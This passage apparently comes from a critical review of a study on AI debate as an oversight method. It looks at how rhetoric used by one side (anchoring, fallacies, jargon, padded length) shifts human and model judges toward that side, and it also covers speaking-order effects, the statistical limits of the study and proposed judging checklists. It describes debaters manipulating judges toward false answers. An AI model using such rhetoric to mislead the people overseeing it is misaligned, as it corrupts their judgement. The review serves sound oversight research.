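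The model fits the plain debates poorly. It assumes equal shifts in both directions and so predicts that judges would choose A in 61.0% of them. Judges chose A in 70.8%, more than the 66.9% when A used the rhetoric. A's share fell to 49.7% when B used it, which accounts for all of the movement toward the side using the rhetoric. The mismatch may be chance (a rough test gives p ≈ 0.05), but the 8.6-point shift is an average for the two sides and does not describe how far each one moved from a plain debate.

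The separate estimates all point the same way, but none is statistically significant, even before correction for testing four of them:

| Rhetoric | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 |
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 |

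Only 72 to 76 judges saw each kind of rhetoric, too few to establish an effect of this size or to rank the four kinds. The estimate for length is also hard to interpret as a bias, because the longer speeches contained an extra reason as well as extra words, and a judge who has not read the story may sensibly give that reason some weight. The pooled result does not depend on length, since combining the other three estimates gives a shift of about 8 points (p ≈ .02).

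### Judges who noticed the rhetoric

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about biased debating. They reported noticing it in 55% of the manipulated debates, but also in 49% of the plain ones. Of the 297 judges of manipulated debates, only 88 (30%) correctly named the manipulated side, and 33 (11%) identified the kind of rhetoric. The 88 who named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = .014).

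Noticing the rhetoric may have helped these judges resist it. But they answered the questions after giving their verdicts, so a judge who had already rejected one side may have been more likely to call it biased. The 88 judges were also about as accurate as the rest (52% compared with 51%). Discounting a manipulated side leads to the right answer only when that side is wrong, and here it was right about half the time.

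Judges who said they were familiar with the kind of rhetoric in their debate chose the manipulated side as often as judges who did not. Experience of judging or taking part in debates was not associated with higher accuracy either, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

### Physical evidence and the necklace

The researchers also analysed 242 written explanations. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for those who relied on anything else, such as opportunity or a suspect's behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to certain kinds of evidence might help them.

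Almost all of this advantage comes from the necklace story, where judges who cited physical evidence were right 85% of the time (29 of 34), compared with 25% for the others (4 of 16). In a story about a missing high-school quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the others (63% compared with 76%). Only three judges cited physical evidence in the remaining two stories, which people found hardest.

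In the necklace story, the heel marks in the carpet pointed to the culprit. Many judges who blamed the colonel cited his pockets as a sign that he had the opportunity to hide the necklace. The kind of evidence a judge cited therefore partly reflected which suspect they had chosen, and telling judges to look for physical evidence might not have changed their choice. Citing physical evidence did not protect judges against rhetoric either, since those who cited it sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

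### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < .001). The difference was larger in the plain debates, at 75% compared with 32%. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial order effect and say that their balanced design rules out confounding.

The true side always spoke first in two stories and always spoke second in the other two, so comparing the speaking orders also means comparing different pairs of stories. The accuracies below are for judges who explained their verdicts. The last column shows the culprit's share of the "guilty" votes that the website's readers gave to either the culprit or the rival.

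| Story | First speaker | Judges right | Readers' votes for the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | True side | 72% | 84% |
| The Diamond Necklace | True side | 66% | 53% |
| The Missing Briefcase | False side | 29% | 58% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | False side | 51% | 86% |

If order made no difference, the two stories in which the true side spoke first would still have the two highest accuracies one time in six. The reported p-value is far smaller because it was calculated as if the 369 judges were independent tests of order, even though order varied only between the four stories.

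The readers' votes are some evidence that the effect is real. On average, 68% of readers voted for the culprit in the first pair of stories and 72% in the second, which suggests that the pairs were about equally difficult, yet the judges did much better on the first. But the judges, unlike the readers, saw only a debate about each story, which may have made the case against the culprit seem stronger or weaker than it did in the full story.

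Judges chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This difference is not independent evidence of their general preference for side A, because both findings come from the same verdicts and A always spoke first.

Model judges have tended to favour the later speaker instead. In debates where the two sides took turns, Carro and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku significantly favoured the second debater in five of six pairings of models. *Debatrix* (2024) reports that GPT-4, judging competition debates between four teams, always picked one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, usually the last to speak. Both papers suggest this happens because the last speaker can refute the others without anyone replying.

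Six AI models also judged the four plain detective debates. The models chose the second speaker in 15 of their 24 verdicts, while people chose the first speaker in 51 of 72. Both groups read the same debates, so differences in difficulty alone cannot explain why they leaned in opposite directions. Four debates are too few to tell whether people and models responded differently to speaking order or found different suspects plausible.

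A theoretical paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), proposes testing a debate by reversing the order. If the reversal greatly changes the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. Liu and colleagues did not reverse the order of any debate. *When Order Matters* (2026) compares both orders with the same models, questions and rules, but it studies how models influence each other's answers, not how a judge decides.

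Developers can have both sides write at the same time or draw the speaking order at random, which turns a judge's preference for the first or last speaker into random error.

### Whether debate passes the bias on

The experiment supports the claim that rhetoric on one side can influence people even when they also read a case for the other side. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's title, that cognitive biases compromise debate. Several features of the design limit how far this result applies to debate as a training method.

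The researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to add the rhetoric but left the other side's speeches as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy, translate the jargon or answer the extra reason in the longer speeches. Even in the plain debates, the researchers instructed debaters to answer a planned summary of the other side's claim rather than its actual wording. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an opponent who notices a trick can persuade the judge to disregard it, as debate requires.

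Only one side used the rhetoric, so the design also prevented the bias from cancelling out, as it might if both sides exploited it. The 8.6-point shift measures how much a debater gains by using the technique against an opponent who doesn't. It doesn't predict how often the honest side would win if both sides used it.

To find out whether debate inherits a bias, researchers would also need to know how strong the bias is without debate. Liu and colleagues did not test this, so their results are compatible with debate weakening the bias, passing it on in full or strengthening it. If the same rhetoric moved judges by 20 points when they compared two accusations without rebuttals, the 8.6-point shift with debate would mean that debate removed more than half of the effect. If the shift without rebuttals were only 3 points, debate would have made the bias worse.

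The researchers also had six models judge each manipulated debate. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it, and otherwise generated it again. Some of the effects on models were large. In one debate about a stolen school trophy, five of the six models chose the culprit in the plain version, but all six accused the innocent suspect when the false side used jargon.

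Because of this screening, 8.6 points probably overestimates the average effect of such rhetoric. The plain speeches did not have to persuade a model, so some of the shift may come from selecting more persuasive drafts, whatever rhetoric they contained. A better control would put plain rewrites through the same screening. Still, the selection resembles training, where a debater that learns from verdicts also keeps what works, under much stronger selection pressure. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use and did not test whether training would produce them.

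The size of the shift also depends on how hard the question is. Under the fitted model, a rhetoric effect of 0.37 raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 59%, but only from 90% to 93%. Judges of the plain debates were right about half the time, so the evidence as the debaters presented it helped them little, and rhetoric could change their decisions the most. The same techniques might have had less effect if judges had seen verified quotations or been able to question the debaters.

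Finally, the analysis does not account for judges sharing a story or a debate. The model has no term for either, and the researchers calculated the interval by resampling individual judges. Sharing a story matters less for the main result than for speaking order, because both sides used the rhetoric in every story, so a story that generally favours side A has little influence on the estimate. But each manipulated debate had only about 4.6 judges, all responding to the same wording. By the formula given earlier for judges who share errors, a correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same debate would multiply the variance by 1.36 and widen the interval to roughly 2 to 15 points, which still excludes zero.

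The effect may differ from story to story. Adding more judges makes the estimate for these four stories more precise, but all four could be unusually easy or hard to manipulate, and only testing more stories would show whether they are.

### Checklists and explicit criteria

Liu and colleagues propose that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the answers to counterarguments separately before they choose a winner. They point to scoring rubrics in competitive debating and to work by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) on how court judges decide. According to Liu and colleagues, checklists and similar aids have reduced variation between judges' decisions, but less variation doesn't necessarily mean fewer systematic errors. Liu and colleagues did not test any of these remedies.

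Results from model judges offer some support. In *Debatrix*, models that analysed separate dimensions of a debate before reaching an overall verdict consistently outperformed versions that judged everything at once. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the result concerns overall accuracy, not resistance to rhetoric on one side.

The evidence from people is less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could research the answers online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its claims. The list gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Like a checklist, the list directed people's attention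 to particular points, but these concerned the facts of each answer, not how to judge an argument.

Extra instructions can also backfire, as they did for the smaller Qwen judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The proposed criteria might introduce their own biases. A judge who scores each side on its supporting evidence could favour the longer case because it contains more reasons, and scoring the answers to counterarguments could favour whoever speaks last. Researchers could test for these biases by giving the criteria to a random half of the judges and running every debate in both speaking orders, with an opponent who can reply to the rhetoric.
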